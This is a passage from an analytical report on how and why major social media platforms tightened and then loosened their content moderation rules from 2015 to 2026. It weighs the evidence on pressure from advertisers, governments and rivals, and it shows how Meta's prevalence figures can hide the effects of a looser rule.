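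This study is observational, so it cannot rule out a common cause. For example, if a platform's own staff discover a serious new form of abuse, the discovery may lead to both a news story and a new rule. Marchal and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. Still, the association holds after controlling for total coverage and rivals' behavior, which makes it better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, and at least some of it probably comes from companies reacting to criticism.

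### Why regulators and rivals seem to slow changes

Platforms changed their rules less often when there was more news of regulatory action, and also when a competitor had recently changed its own. These two results are counterintuitive, since one would expect a company to revise its rules under regulatory pressure and to copy its rivals.

The regulatory result may partly reflect how the study measured pressure. It counted news articles about regulatory action, and newspapers can cover an investigation for years before anyone orders a company to do anything. Meanwhile, the company has reasons not to revise its text, since a revision might look like an admission or fail to satisfy the regulator. It may make more sense to wait and do one large rewrite, which would produce fewer but more important changes.

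The measures also overlap. A critical story about a fine adds to negative coverage, total coverage and regulatory news, but each hazard ratio describes a rise in one measure with the others held fixed. If the story counted as one unit on each scale, the combined ratio would be 1.06 × 0.98 × 0.87, or about 0.90. The model would then predict a slightly lower rate of rule changes after such a story, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which criticism forces companies to act. When measures rise and fall together, it can also be difficult to separate their effects, so the individual ratios are less certain than their small error margins suggest.

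These findings don't show that regulation is weak. A legal deadline can force a platform to rewrite its rules long after press coverage has ended, and a legal duty can keep a rule in place, which would appear in these data as no change.

The competitor result may be an artifact of gap length. The variable records whether any rival changed its rules between two of a platform's own changes, and a longer gap gives rivals more time to do so. At the average rates in the data, a five-month gap at YouTube would almost certainly contain a change at Facebook or Twitter, while a one-week gap usually would not. If the variable has a single value for each gap, long gaps will tend to include rivals' changes even when the companies ignore each other, and the ratio will fall below 1. If Marchal and colleagues updated the variable week by week, this explanation fails. In that case, companies may wait to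 see how a rival's change is received, or they may face less pressure while the rival takes the criticism.

Either way, the ratio of 0.68 is weak evidence of whether companies weaken their safeguards to match a rival, because a new clause in Twitter's privacy policy and the removal of a rule against hate speech count equally as a competitor's change.

### Counting announcements

Companies can also change their rules through blog posts. Decode Democracy's *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counted 321 such changes at nine platforms in the 18 months from August 2019 to January 2021, which included the start of the pandemic and a presidential election. Of these, 123 concerned elections and related political content, 53 public health, and 43 violence and extremism. The rest covered privacy, user controls and general operations.

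Facebook alone accounted for 110 changes, or about six a month, compared with fewer than one a month in the archive's data for 2007 to 2021. The period was unusually busy, but the two sources also define a change differently. Decode Democracy, a group that campaigned against political deception online, worked from press releases and news reports and included prominent cases of companies enforcing existing rules. It also counted reversals as changes. For example, Facebook banned ads for hand sanitizer in March 2020 and lifted the ban that August, which added to the count even though Facebook ended up with its old rule.

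Decode Democracy concludes that platforms act only when crises and public pressure force them to. Some of its examples are persuasive, such as Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial in October 2020, which followed years of demands from Jewish organizations and a campaign by survivors. The counts are weaker evidence. The group notes that 27 of Facebook's 33 election-related changes came after the Iowa caucuses of February 3, 2020. But about two thirds of the period fell after that date, so about 22 of the changes would have come after it if they had been evenly spread. Platforms also could not have written rules about Covid-19 before the disease appeared. Many of those changes were surely responses to new evidence of harm as well as to pressure, and a timeline cannot separate the two.

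Mozilla's *Misinformation in the 2020 US Elections* (2021), a similar timeline from the foundation behind the Firefox browser, warns that the number of changes does not measure how strictly platforms enforced them or how well they worked.

### Which way the rules moved

Studies that record whether rules became stricter or looser suggest that hate speech rules have tightened over a long period. In *Scope Creep*, Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou (2023) traced the hate speech policies of eight platforms from their founding. Early policies banned little beyond racist speech or the promotion of hatred, but later ones also banned harmful stereotypes, conspiracy theories about protected groups and curses aimed at them. The average number of protected characteristics, such as religion or disability, has more than doubled since 2010.

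The study comes from a project that campaigns for free speech, and its title reflects its view of the trend, but it is easy to check that the lists grew longer. It is less clear how far thresholds moved, because some of the additions may describe content that moderators were already removing. Mchangama and colleagues suspect that pressure from the public, advertisers and governments caused the expansion, but they did not test this.

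The data Marchal and colleagues used end in early 2021, before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and several large platforms loosened some of their rules. In HIIG's *Two years after the takeover* (2024), Adrian Kopps used the archive to compare Twitter's rules before and after the purchase. The company, now called X, had dropped most of its rules against misinformation but extended those against child abuse and violent threats. It had loosened its rules on hateful conduct in some ways and tightened them in others, and had made its penalties milder. A count of changes would not distinguish between these revisions. Kopps's comparison is a qualitative reading of one company's texts, but it fits the prediction that rules about false beliefs are easier to drop than rules against serious and direct harm.

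*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) tracks the rules that volunteer moderators wrote for individual Reddit communities between 2011 and 2023. It identifies 30 moves from a broad set of rules to a strict one and 25 moves back. These similar totals don't show how the rules changed before and after the moves. Communities that moved to a strict set did so after a gradual build-up. For instance, the share of them with a rule against spam rose from 39% to 67% over the six snapshots of the rules before the move. Communities that moved the other way showed no rebound afterward.

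But the study counts a community as "strict" mostly for having rules about spam, formatting and enforcement. Among communities that became less strict by this measure, the share with a rule against harassment, the subject closest to a harm threshold, rose to 100%.

None of these studies combines the direction of rule changes with a measure of pressure across many platforms, though the material for such a study exists. Ireland and Beelen propose using their collection to examine how terms respond to court decisions and regulation. Christian Katzenbach, who leads the Bremen archive and co-wrote the study of press coverage, announced work on how misinformation became an issue in platforms' rules between 2005 and 2023 in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting* (2024).

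The record for AI assistants is much shorter. Open Terms Archive, a project that works with the Bremen group, began tracking the terms of generative AI services on November 11, 2025. The collection covers 56 documents from 12 services. Its software checks them twice a day, so its dates for changes are far more precise than those from the old Wayback Machine copies. A year of data is too little to build a comparable model of what makes AI companies rewrite their rules, especially if each document changes only once or twice a year.

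## Case histories: how platforms tightened and then loosened their rules

From about 2015 to early 2021, the large American platforms tightened their rules on almost every contested subject. Since late 2022 they have loosened many of the same rules. They usually gave a reason for each change. The companies were under pressure at nearly every step, so pressure alone is weak evidence that it caused a change. Internal emails and admissions that embarrass the company are better evidence that it gave in. If a company changed a rule before the pressure started, it probably had other reasons.

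### Terrorism, Myanmar and hate speech

In 2015 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube already banned support for terrorist groups, but they mostly waited for users to report it. After the attacks in Paris that November and in San Bernardino, California, in December, European and American officials pressed them to find it themselves. EFF, a digital rights group, describes how quickly Facebook automated the work. In 2017 the company called its use of AI against extremist posts "fairly recent". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed before any person saw it. (This is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how much Facebook missed.)

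Enforcement became far stricter, though the written rule barely changed. Governments had asked for stricter enforcement, but the attacks had given new evidence of harm and the technology was improving, so pressure was probably one cause among several. The stricter filters also made harmful mistakes. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody could know how much evidence of serious crimes was disappearing.

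Local groups in Myanmar had warned Facebook for years about posts inciting violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company had very few reviewers who could read Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove some 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The following March, UN investigators blamed social media for helping to spread the hatred, and the story got worldwide attention. Facebook hired more Burmese speakers. In July 2018 it extended its ban on calls for violence to cover false rumors that could contribute to imminent violence, and in August it removed the army commander's account. It later conceded that it had done too little. Facebook was responding to enormous harm, not just placating its critics, but it acted mainly after the outcry, which probably explains the timing.

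*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook's general rule on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024. Length is only a rough guide to strictness. When Facebook rewrote its rules in 2015, a manager insisted that the company was explaining its policies better and had not changed them. Some later additions were exceptions, which allow more speech.

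### Two advertiser boycotts

In March 2017 *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was running well-known brands' advertisements on extremist videos. The British government and several large companies suspended their advertising. Google apologized within days and promised to keep ads off videos that attacked people for their race, religion or sex. In January 2018 it also raised the minimum for earning money on YouTube to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. Google presented the first of these changes as a response to its advertisers, so the evidence that they caused it is unusually strong. But the changes mostly affected which videos could carry ads, and a video that lost its ads could stay on YouTube.

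It is uncertain how much the 2020 advertising boycott changed Facebook's rules. After the murder of George Floyd, civil rights groups urged companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July, and more than 1,000 joined. On June 26, the day Unilever announced that it would pause its ads, Mark Zuckerberg extended Facebook's ban on hateful advertising to ads claiming that people of a particular race, religion or immigration status threaten others. He also promised to label posts that broke the rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy. He gave the coming election as his reason, and reportedly told employees that he would not change policies over a small share of revenue. The boycott did little financial damage, and Facebook's revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier.

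The date of the announcement suggests that the boycott mattered, but probably more through bad publicity than lost sales. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, and most of them kept buying ads. Its larger concession, the ban on Holocaust denial, came in October, after the boycott's main month.

### Elections, political ads and Donald Trump

The platforms were acting against election misinformation before the 2020 campaign. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) dates Facebook's fact-checking and demotion of misleading election claims to 2016. In late 2019 Facebook added measures against foreign interference and attempts to keep people from voting. Russian interference in the 2016 election was a good reason for these measures, and Congress and the press had also spent three years criticizing Facebook over it.

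Platforms responded to the same controversy over political advertising with different rules. Facebook decided in 2019 not to fact-check politicians' ads and was heavily criticized for it. That November, Twitter banned nearly all political ads, arguing that politicians should earn their reach rather than buy it. The ban cost Twitter little revenue because it sold few such ads. The same month, Google limited how narrowly campaigns could target voters. Facebook kept accepting new political ads until the last week of the 2020 campaign. It stopped running political ads altogether after the polls closed, citing the risk of confusion about the result, and allowed them again in March 2021.

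Platforms also came to regret some decisions they made under pressure. A month before the 2020 election, several suppressed a newspaper story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden. The FBI had warned them to expect leaks of hacked material from Russia. Zuckerberg later admitted that Facebook should not have demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers (Pringle, 2024, *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content*). Facebook has since ended the practice.

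In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that denied Biden's victory, after weeks of complaints about them. The rule, as quoted by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, applied to claims that "widespread fraud or errors changed the outcome" of the election. YouTube said it acted because enough states had certified their results. The certifications were new evidence, though critics had been asking for the rule before then.

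The suspension of Donald Trump reversed a policy of leniency toward politicians. Facebook and Twitter had often left up posts by leaders that broke their rules, because they thought the public should see them. On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Facebook suspended him the next day, Twitter banned him permanently on January 8, and YouTube suspended him on January 12. All three cited the risk of further violence, and the riot was strong evidence of that risk. But Trump was also about to leave office and Democrats were about to control both houses of Congress, so the platforms suddenly risked much less by offending him. The timing alone cannot show how much each of these causes mattered. Facebook was clearly improvising, however. Its Oversight Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and Facebook changed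 it to two years.

### COVID-19 and the Biden White House

Platforms tightened their rules on COVID-19 under two presidents. Facebook had been removing some false health claims since 2018. In January 2020 it began deleting false claims about coronavirus cures, and Twitter and YouTube followed that spring. YouTube extended its rule to cover false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, while Trump was still president. By then it had removed roughly 200,000 videos.

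After Biden took office in January 2021, White House officials repeatedly pushed platforms, mainly Facebook, to suppress false claims about vaccines, and sometimes recommended policy changes. One official, annoyed that a post was still up, wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another told Facebook that the White House was "considering our options". In public, officials raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and platforms' protection under Section 230. In terms of the cost rule, they were threatening to raise the penalty for leaving a harmful post up.

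Two states and five social media users sued the government for censorship. A federal appeals court largely agreed with them, finding that officials had probably coerced the platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the resulting order by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the government was likely to cause a platform to restrict their posts in future. The justices therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

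The ruling is still useful on causation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, pointed out that platforms had restricted similar posts before the officials got involved, and had sometimes told the White House that a post it flagged did not break their rules. She accepted that the government had played a role in at least some of the platforms' decisions, but the lower courts had not traced any particular decision to it. By 2022 the officials were sending far fewer messages, yet the platforms kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules, so a rule could outlast the pressure behind it, at least for a while.

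Facebook's handling of the claim that COVID-19 was man-made shows how hard it is to trace the cause of a single decision, even with internal emails. Facebook had demoted such claims in 2020 and started removing them in February 2021. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, reports that in July 2021 a Facebook executive, Nick Clegg, asked colleagues why the company had removed them. One replied, "We were under pressure from the administration and others to do more." But according to the Supreme Court record, Facebook announced the February change before White House officials began communicating with the company. Perhaps the employee meant the "others", or had the order of events wrong. Pressure may also have kept the rule in place after Facebook had adopted it for different reasons.

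Facebook dropped the rule on May 26, 2021, the day Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look further into the virus's origin. The company cited the continuing investigations and advice from health experts. Jordan and Comer (2021), two Republican congressmen, wrote to Facebook that June and cited a newspaper editorial accusing it of acting in tandem with the government. The dates fit that accusation, but respected scientists had also begun to take the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. If Facebook was responding to new evidence, it was right to drop the rule.

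In an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, who by then chaired the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg called the government's pressure wrong and said Meta had changed its enforcement "in the wake of this pressure". He also insisted that the decisions had been Meta's own. The letter is better evidence of influence than anything the plaintiffs proved about their own posts, but it is weaker because Zuckerberg was writing to the company's chief critic in Congress, ten weeks before an election that Jordan's party might win.

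### Twitter's new owner and the reversals of 2023

The first big loosening came about because Twitter changed owners. Elon Musk, who had complained for months that Twitter suppressed speech, bought it on October 27, 2022. On November 19 he restored Trump's account after a poll of Twitter users narrowly favored it. Four days later Twitter stopped enforcing its rule against misleading claims about COVID-19. It posted a short notice on its website but gave no real explanation. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) notes that Musk also fired most of the company's content moderators.

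Musk made these changes despite strong pressure from advertisers, many of whom left. In September 2023 he said American advertising revenue had fallen 60% and blamed a civil rights group's campaign. He still did not restore the rules. A boycott works only if the person in charge minds losing the money, and Musk, who controlled the company, was willing to lose a great deal. He did restore one source of income in August 2023, when the company began accepting ads from American candidates and parties again.

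Trump's other accounts returned in early 2023, after he had announced that he was running for president. Meta restored his Facebook and Instagram accounts that February, saying the risk to public safety had fallen enough, but it set heavier penalties for new violations. YouTube followed in March, citing voters' interest in hearing from the major candidates. In July 2024, shortly before Trump became the Republican nominee, Meta removed the heavier penalties. Two years without another riot were some evidence that the danger had passed. But his candidacy also made the accounts much harder to keep closed, and the companies more or less admitted this when they talked about voters.

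In June 2023 YouTube dropped its rule against false claims about the 2020 election, saying that removing such videos could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It was sensible to reconsider a two-and-a-half-year-old rule on those grounds, but YouTube published no data to support its conclusion. Republicans had taken control of the House of Representatives that January, and Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed YouTube's owner, Alphabet, in February. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but also with YouTube having seen Twitter and Meta let Trump back without much damage, and no public document establishes which mattered more.

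Meta's changes to its COVID-19 rules that month were more plausibly a response to facts. It stopped removing false claims about the disease in countries that had ended their national emergencies, including the United States. YouTube kept its separate COVID-19 rules until December 2024, then applied its general policy on medical misinformation instead.

### Meta's decision of January 7, 2025

In his August 2024 letter Zuckerberg had also promised not to compromise Meta's standards "due to pressure from any administration in either direction". Trump won the election that November. On January 7, 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, announced the largest loosening in the company's history. Three of the changes moved harm thresholds or replaced a safeguard:

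- **Fact-checking.** Meta had paid outside organizations to check posts and had shown false ones to fewer people. In the United States it replaced them with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which users write corrections.
- **Hateful conduct.** Meta removed restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. CNN (2025) reports that it dropped a ban on denying that protected groups exist and began to allow arguments for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their sex.
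- **Detection.** Filters had scanned for every kind of violation. Meta now aimed them at illegal and "high severity" content, such as terrorism, drugs and child exploitation, and mostly waited for users to report the rest. It also required its filters to be much more confident before they removed a post.

In Zuckerberg's account, the last change deliberately moved the threshold rather than improving the filter. He was unusually frank that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for fewer wrongful removals.

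The hateful conduct rule shrank much less than the announcement suggested. Keydar and colleagues put the new version at roughly 1,300 words, down from 1,600. It still banned slurs and comparisons of people to insects or disease. The cuts were to the subjects that Republican politicians talked about most.

There is good evidence that politics affected Meta's decision. Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point" and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. In an interview transcribed by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, Meta's new head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, praised the incoming president as a defender of free expression. When reporters asked Trump whether his past threats against Zuckerberg had produced the changes, he answered "probably". The Oversight Board later criticized Meta for announcing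 the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. Both would be expected if Meta had timed the announcement to the political calendar.

Other reasons probably contributed. Zuckerberg had given a speech in favor of free expression in 2019, long before he needed Trump's goodwill. FIRE, a free speech group, found that the changes closely followed recommendations it had published in 2024, so Meta did not invent the ideas for the new president. Less moderation also costs less. On balance, the election best explains the timing and the focus on immigration and gender, while the worry about mistakes better explains the change to the filters.

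### YouTube's quiet move from a quarter to a half

YouTube loosened its enforcement three weeks before Meta and told nobody outside the company. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes the training material that YouTube gave its moderators. Previously, moderators removed a public-interest video if a quarter of it broke the rules. From December 18, 2024, they could leave it up if up to half of it did.

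The definition of public interest was broad and included discussion of elections, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration and censorship. YouTube told moderators to lean against removal when the value of free expression "may outweigh harm risk", and to take doubtful cases to their superiors. It also gave them real examples. One video falsely claimed that COVID-19 vaccines alter people's genes but stayed up because it covered current news and did not explicitly tell people to avoid vaccination. In a South Korean video more than three hours long, a commentator imagined the country's former president under a guillotine. YouTube approved it, partly because an execution by guillotine was "not feasible".

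A YouTube spokesperson, Nicole Bell, said that the company updates these exceptions as public discussion changes, and that it still aimed to limit "egregious harm". She added that YouTube had also tightened its rules that year on sending viewers to gambling websites. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. This increase is consistent with the investigation, because removals can rise when people upload more hateful videos or filters catch more of them, even while moderators let more political videos stay up.

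The *Times* presents the change as part of a retreat under Republican pressure, and the timing, six weeks after the election, fits that account. But YouTube had begun to exempt clips of candidates before the vote, and no internal document in the story mentions Trump's threats or Congress as a reason. There is excellent evidence that the threshold moved but only circumstantial evidence of why. Comparing only the published rules would not have revealed the change.

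### Pressure to moderate less

House Republicans spent about three years investigating whether the Biden administration had forced YouTube to remove videos. In September 2025, Alphabet's lawyers sent them a letter that mostly gave them what they wanted. The Associated Press' *YouTube To Start Bringing Back Creators Banned for COVID-19 and Election Misinformation* quotes the lawyers as complaining of "repeated and sustained outreach" by senior Biden officials about videos that broke no rule. The company also said it valued conservative voices and offered a way to return to people it had banned under rules it had since dropped.

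A month later Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to YouTube that 20 Alphabet employees had given the committee a different account. A senior executive who worked on YouTube's safety policies did not recall changing the vaccine rule because of the administration, and others said they could not recall any threat. Raskin chose the quotations to make his case, and "not that I can recall" is a cautious answer. But the witnesses faced criminal penalties for lying, while the lawyers' letter was unsworn.

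The two accounts conflict less than either party claimed. Alphabet's lawyers wrote that the company had "consistently fought against those efforts". If so, officials asked YouTube to remove videos and YouTube made its own decisions, roughly as the employees described. But the company chose to emphasize the old pressure when a new administration wanted to hear about it. Within days, YouTube also agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his 2021 suspension. Meta had settled a similar suit for $25 million that January.

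Federal regulators also put pressure on advertisers. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of two large advertising companies on the condition that they not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. A boycott like the one in 2020 would now be legally riskier to organize, so one of the main pressures for stricter rules has weakened.

In March 2026 the Justice Department settled the *Murthy* case. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the settlement bars three federal bodies from threatening five platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' speech. It does not protect other users, and officials can still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful. It also does not cover the White House, which had sent the most aggressive messages in 2021. By the time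 of the settlement, Trump's government shared the plaintiffs' view of the case, so neither side had much reason to test the evidence. DiResta stresses that the settlement contains no finding that the Biden administration coerced anyone.

The evidence that government pressure moved thresholds is incomplete for both the tightening and the loosening. Biden's officials made many documented requests, but a court that examined them did not find a clear link to particular removals. Trump and his allies made more overt threats, and Zuckerberg cited the election in his announcement, but no court has examined whether those threats caused Meta's changes. Given this record, it would be odd to treat one as coercion and the other as persuasion.

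### Did the companies correct real mistakes?

Meta and YouTube both defend loosening their rules by saying the old ones removed too much, and they are clearly partly right. During the pandemic, YouTube took down videos of local council meetings and of a discussion between Florida's governor and a panel of scientists. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's recognition that its automated systems made many mistakes, and mentioned reports that these systems had wrongly censored LGBTQ+ content, so conservatives were not the only people affected.

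Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. That figure alone doesn't prove that the threshold was too strict, because the other removed posts did break the rules, and some may have been dangerous. But the figure is an average over all removals, and filters are most often wrong about posts that only just pass the threshold. A higher threshold would spare those posts, so Meta's case for raising it is stronger than the average suggests, at least for minor violations.

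Even an accurate filter can distort a debate. Habibi and colleagues applied a common toxicity filter to five million political tweets by American users. Removing every tweet above the usual cut-off changed the mix of content about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. Removing the same number of tweets at random hardly changed it. The difference remained after they corrected for toxic language, so the filter was also removing tweets on subjects that people tend to discuss angrily. The tweets had already passed Twitter's moderation, so these were the effects of additional filtering.

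Reducing mistakes does not justify everything the companies did. Removing a post that denied transgender people exist was correct under Meta's old rule, but the new rule allows such posts, so Meta changed what it considers harmful. Replacing fact-checkers with users did not correct wrongful deletions either, because fact-checks mainly led Meta to label posts and show them to fewer people. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, called the trend "a rapid race to the bottom" and pointed to the money companies save. Before-and-after measurements can partly show whether harmful content increased.

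### Where the platforms stood in 2026

Neither company has returned to its old rules on political speech. In April 2026 Keydar and colleagues still treated Meta's shortened rule on hateful conduct as the current one. YouTube has been tightening its rules on a different subject. Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, reports that in July YouTube stopped paying for more kinds of low-effort, mass-produced AI videos. As in 2017, it restricted payment without restricting the videos. Advertisers dislike appearing beside such videos, and no political party defends them.

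That October YouTube was testing a milder approach to spam, which let channels review videos that might break the policy and edit or delete them (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). Enforcement against false claims looks weak by comparison. In a test described in Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, two fact-checking organizations flagged over 300 French and Spanish videos to the platforms. YouTube didn't reply, and TikTok acted on only a small share. Without an identical test from 2021, this doesn't show that YouTube had become less strict.

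X has kept most of Musk's changes, and the most visible pressure on it has come from Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, not for the posts it left up. European law has had a more direct effect on political advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the European Union in the autumn of 2025 because they considered a new transparency law unworkable. American campaigns could still buy them, so a company can now tighten its threshold on a subject on one continent while loosening it on another.

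### What drove each direction

| Driver | Tightening, about 2015–2021 | Loosening, since 2022 | Evidence that it changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | YouTube's ad rules in 2017, Facebook's in 2020 | Boycott failed to stop Musk | Strong for 2017, moderate for 2020 |
| White House | Biden officials' requests on COVID-19 | Trump's election and threats | Moderate in both directions |
| Congress | Criticism over elections and hate speech | House investigation from 2023 | Mostly timing |
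| Events and new evidence | Terrorist attacks, Myanmar, the pandemic, the Capitol riot | End of the COVID-19 emergency | Strong, but mixed with pressure |
| Change of owner | None | Twitter in 2022 | Strong |
| Rivals | Trump's suspensions within a week | Meta's copy of X's Community Notes | Strong for the copied feature, otherwise weak |
| Complaints about wrongful removal | Little effect | Meta's filters in 2025 | Moderate |

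Advertisers and the White House have the best-documented effects, and both now push less toward caution than they did in 2020. Elections can change a government's demands within months, so rules that depend on its goodwill could be reversed every few years.

Platforms barely changed their rules on some categories of content. Meta kept its filters on terrorism, drugs and child exploitation when it relaxed the rest, and X extended its rules against child abuse under Musk. Bans on material that sexually exploits children, which were backed by law, stayed in place everywhere. YouTube also kept its long-standing bans on nudity and graphic violence, which advertisers had always wanted, with the usual exceptions for educational or artistic work. The rules changed most on vaccines, elections, immigration and gender, where each party saw the other's preferred threshold as a threat.

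## Measurements before and after platforms loosened their rules

Meta's loosening of its written rules and filters in January 2025 is the best opportunity so far to measure how a looser threshold changes what people see. The change had a known date, and over the next 18 months the company, outside watchdogs and campaign groups all published measurements. Meta reported that most kinds of harmful content stayed about as rare as before, while one watchdog found four times as many threats against members of Congress. These findings conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things.

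### Meta's own figures

Meta's main measure is prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Meta estimates it from a sample of content that reviewers label. A prevalence of 0.07% means that seven in every 10,000 views were of posts that broke the rules. Because prevalence counts views, a vile comment that only three people see adds almost nothing to it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) compared the first three months under the new approach with the end of 2024. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The two ranges touch, so the real increase may have been close to zero. Violent and graphic content, which covers gore rather than threats, rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, a relative increase of roughly 40%. Meta attributed both increases to users sharing more of this content, but it admitted that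 its efforts to reduce wrongful removals had contributed to the rise in violent and graphic content.

That August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further increase in violent content to those efforts. Companies rarely volunteer such explanations, so this is good evidence that the looser filters let more violent content through.

By mid-2026 the prevalence of violent content on Facebook was about three times its level before the change:

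| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better training and procedures for reviewers |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

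Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* explains the third row in terms of the reviewers who label the samples. If better training helps them recognize more violations, measured prevalence rises even when people see the same content as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) reported the same effect a year earlier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced another change in method, with AI helping to measure prevalence in later reports. The loosening explains some of the early increase, but nobody outside Meta can say how much of the tripling was due to it.

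Meta partly tightened its filters after loosening them in January. By August it had taken steps to reduce violent content again, and its adjustments that autumn brought the figure down for a while. The company seems to have been reacting to its own measurements, so external pressure isn't needed to explain the tightening.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

Meta also reported that wrongful removals in the United States fell by half between the end of 2024 and March 2025, and by more than 75% by that summer. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure.

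A platform can make fewer wrongful removals without becoming more accurate. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, then turns off half its filters at random and removes 500, 75 of them wrongly. Wrongful removals have halved, but 15% of removals are still wrong, and the platform now leaves up 425 posts that it should have removed.

Meta removed much less content after loosening its rules. In the first quarter of 2025 it took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Meta wanted to rely more on user reports, but these rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

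Accuracy also seems to have improved, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Meta had earlier estimated that 10–20% of removals were wrong. By the third quarter of 2025 the share was under 10% on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the American ones, and Meta notes that its *precision metric* doesn't yet cover every kind of enforcement. Still, if the error rate fell by no more than half while the number of mistakes fell by more than three quarters, much of the drop in mistakes must have come from removing less content.

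Meta made 17.8 million fewer automatic removals in those six months. If 10–20% of them would have been wrong, Meta avoided roughly 2–4 million mistakes and gave up 14–16 million correct removals, or four to nine for each mistake avoided. The true ratio is probably lower, because a higher cut-off first spares the posts least certain to break the rules, and some of the posts no longer break them.

### When the yardstick moves with the rule

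Prevalence has a more basic weakness as a way to judge a looser threshold. It counts views of content that violates the current rule, so when a company allows something it used to ban, views of that content drop out of the figure.

Suppose a platform bans threats and also bans insults about immigrants. It then allows the insults and loosens its filters for everything else. In every million views, the numbers might change like this:

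| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Views of threats, always banned | 300 | 700 |
| Views of insults, now allowed | 400 | 1,600 |
| Prevalence under the rule in force | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Prevalence under the old rule | 0.07% | 0.23% |
| Prevalence under the new rule | 0.03% | 0.07% |

Users see more than twice as many threats and four times as many insults, yet the platform can truthfully report that prevalence has not changed. Conversely, when a company tightens a rule, prevalence can jump because posts that were already there now count as violations.

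Of Meta's figures, those for hate speech are the hardest to compare before and after it loosened its rules. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* (2025) reports that users are now allowed to call gay people "mentally ill" and immigrants "trash". Those posts no longer count as violations, so the figure for hateful conduct could stay flat even if people saw more of them. Bullying and violent content are separate categories, so their figures are more useful.

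Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. Facebook first published a figure for hate speech in 2020, which Culliford reported for Reuters as 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. Facebook has since broadened and then narrowed its definition, so a lower figure today would not prove that users see less of what the company called hate speech in 2020.

Meta could solve this by having reviewers label samples from both periods under both versions of the rule. That would separate the posts it chose to allow from the posts its filters missed.

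### Eight million comments to members of Congress

The largest outside study comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter moderation and had predicted that abuse would surge. Its report *Safety Off*, published in June 2026, covers nearly 8 million Facebook comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta's change. According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, CCDH collected the comments on posts by the 50 House Republicans and 50 House Democrats with the most Facebook followers.

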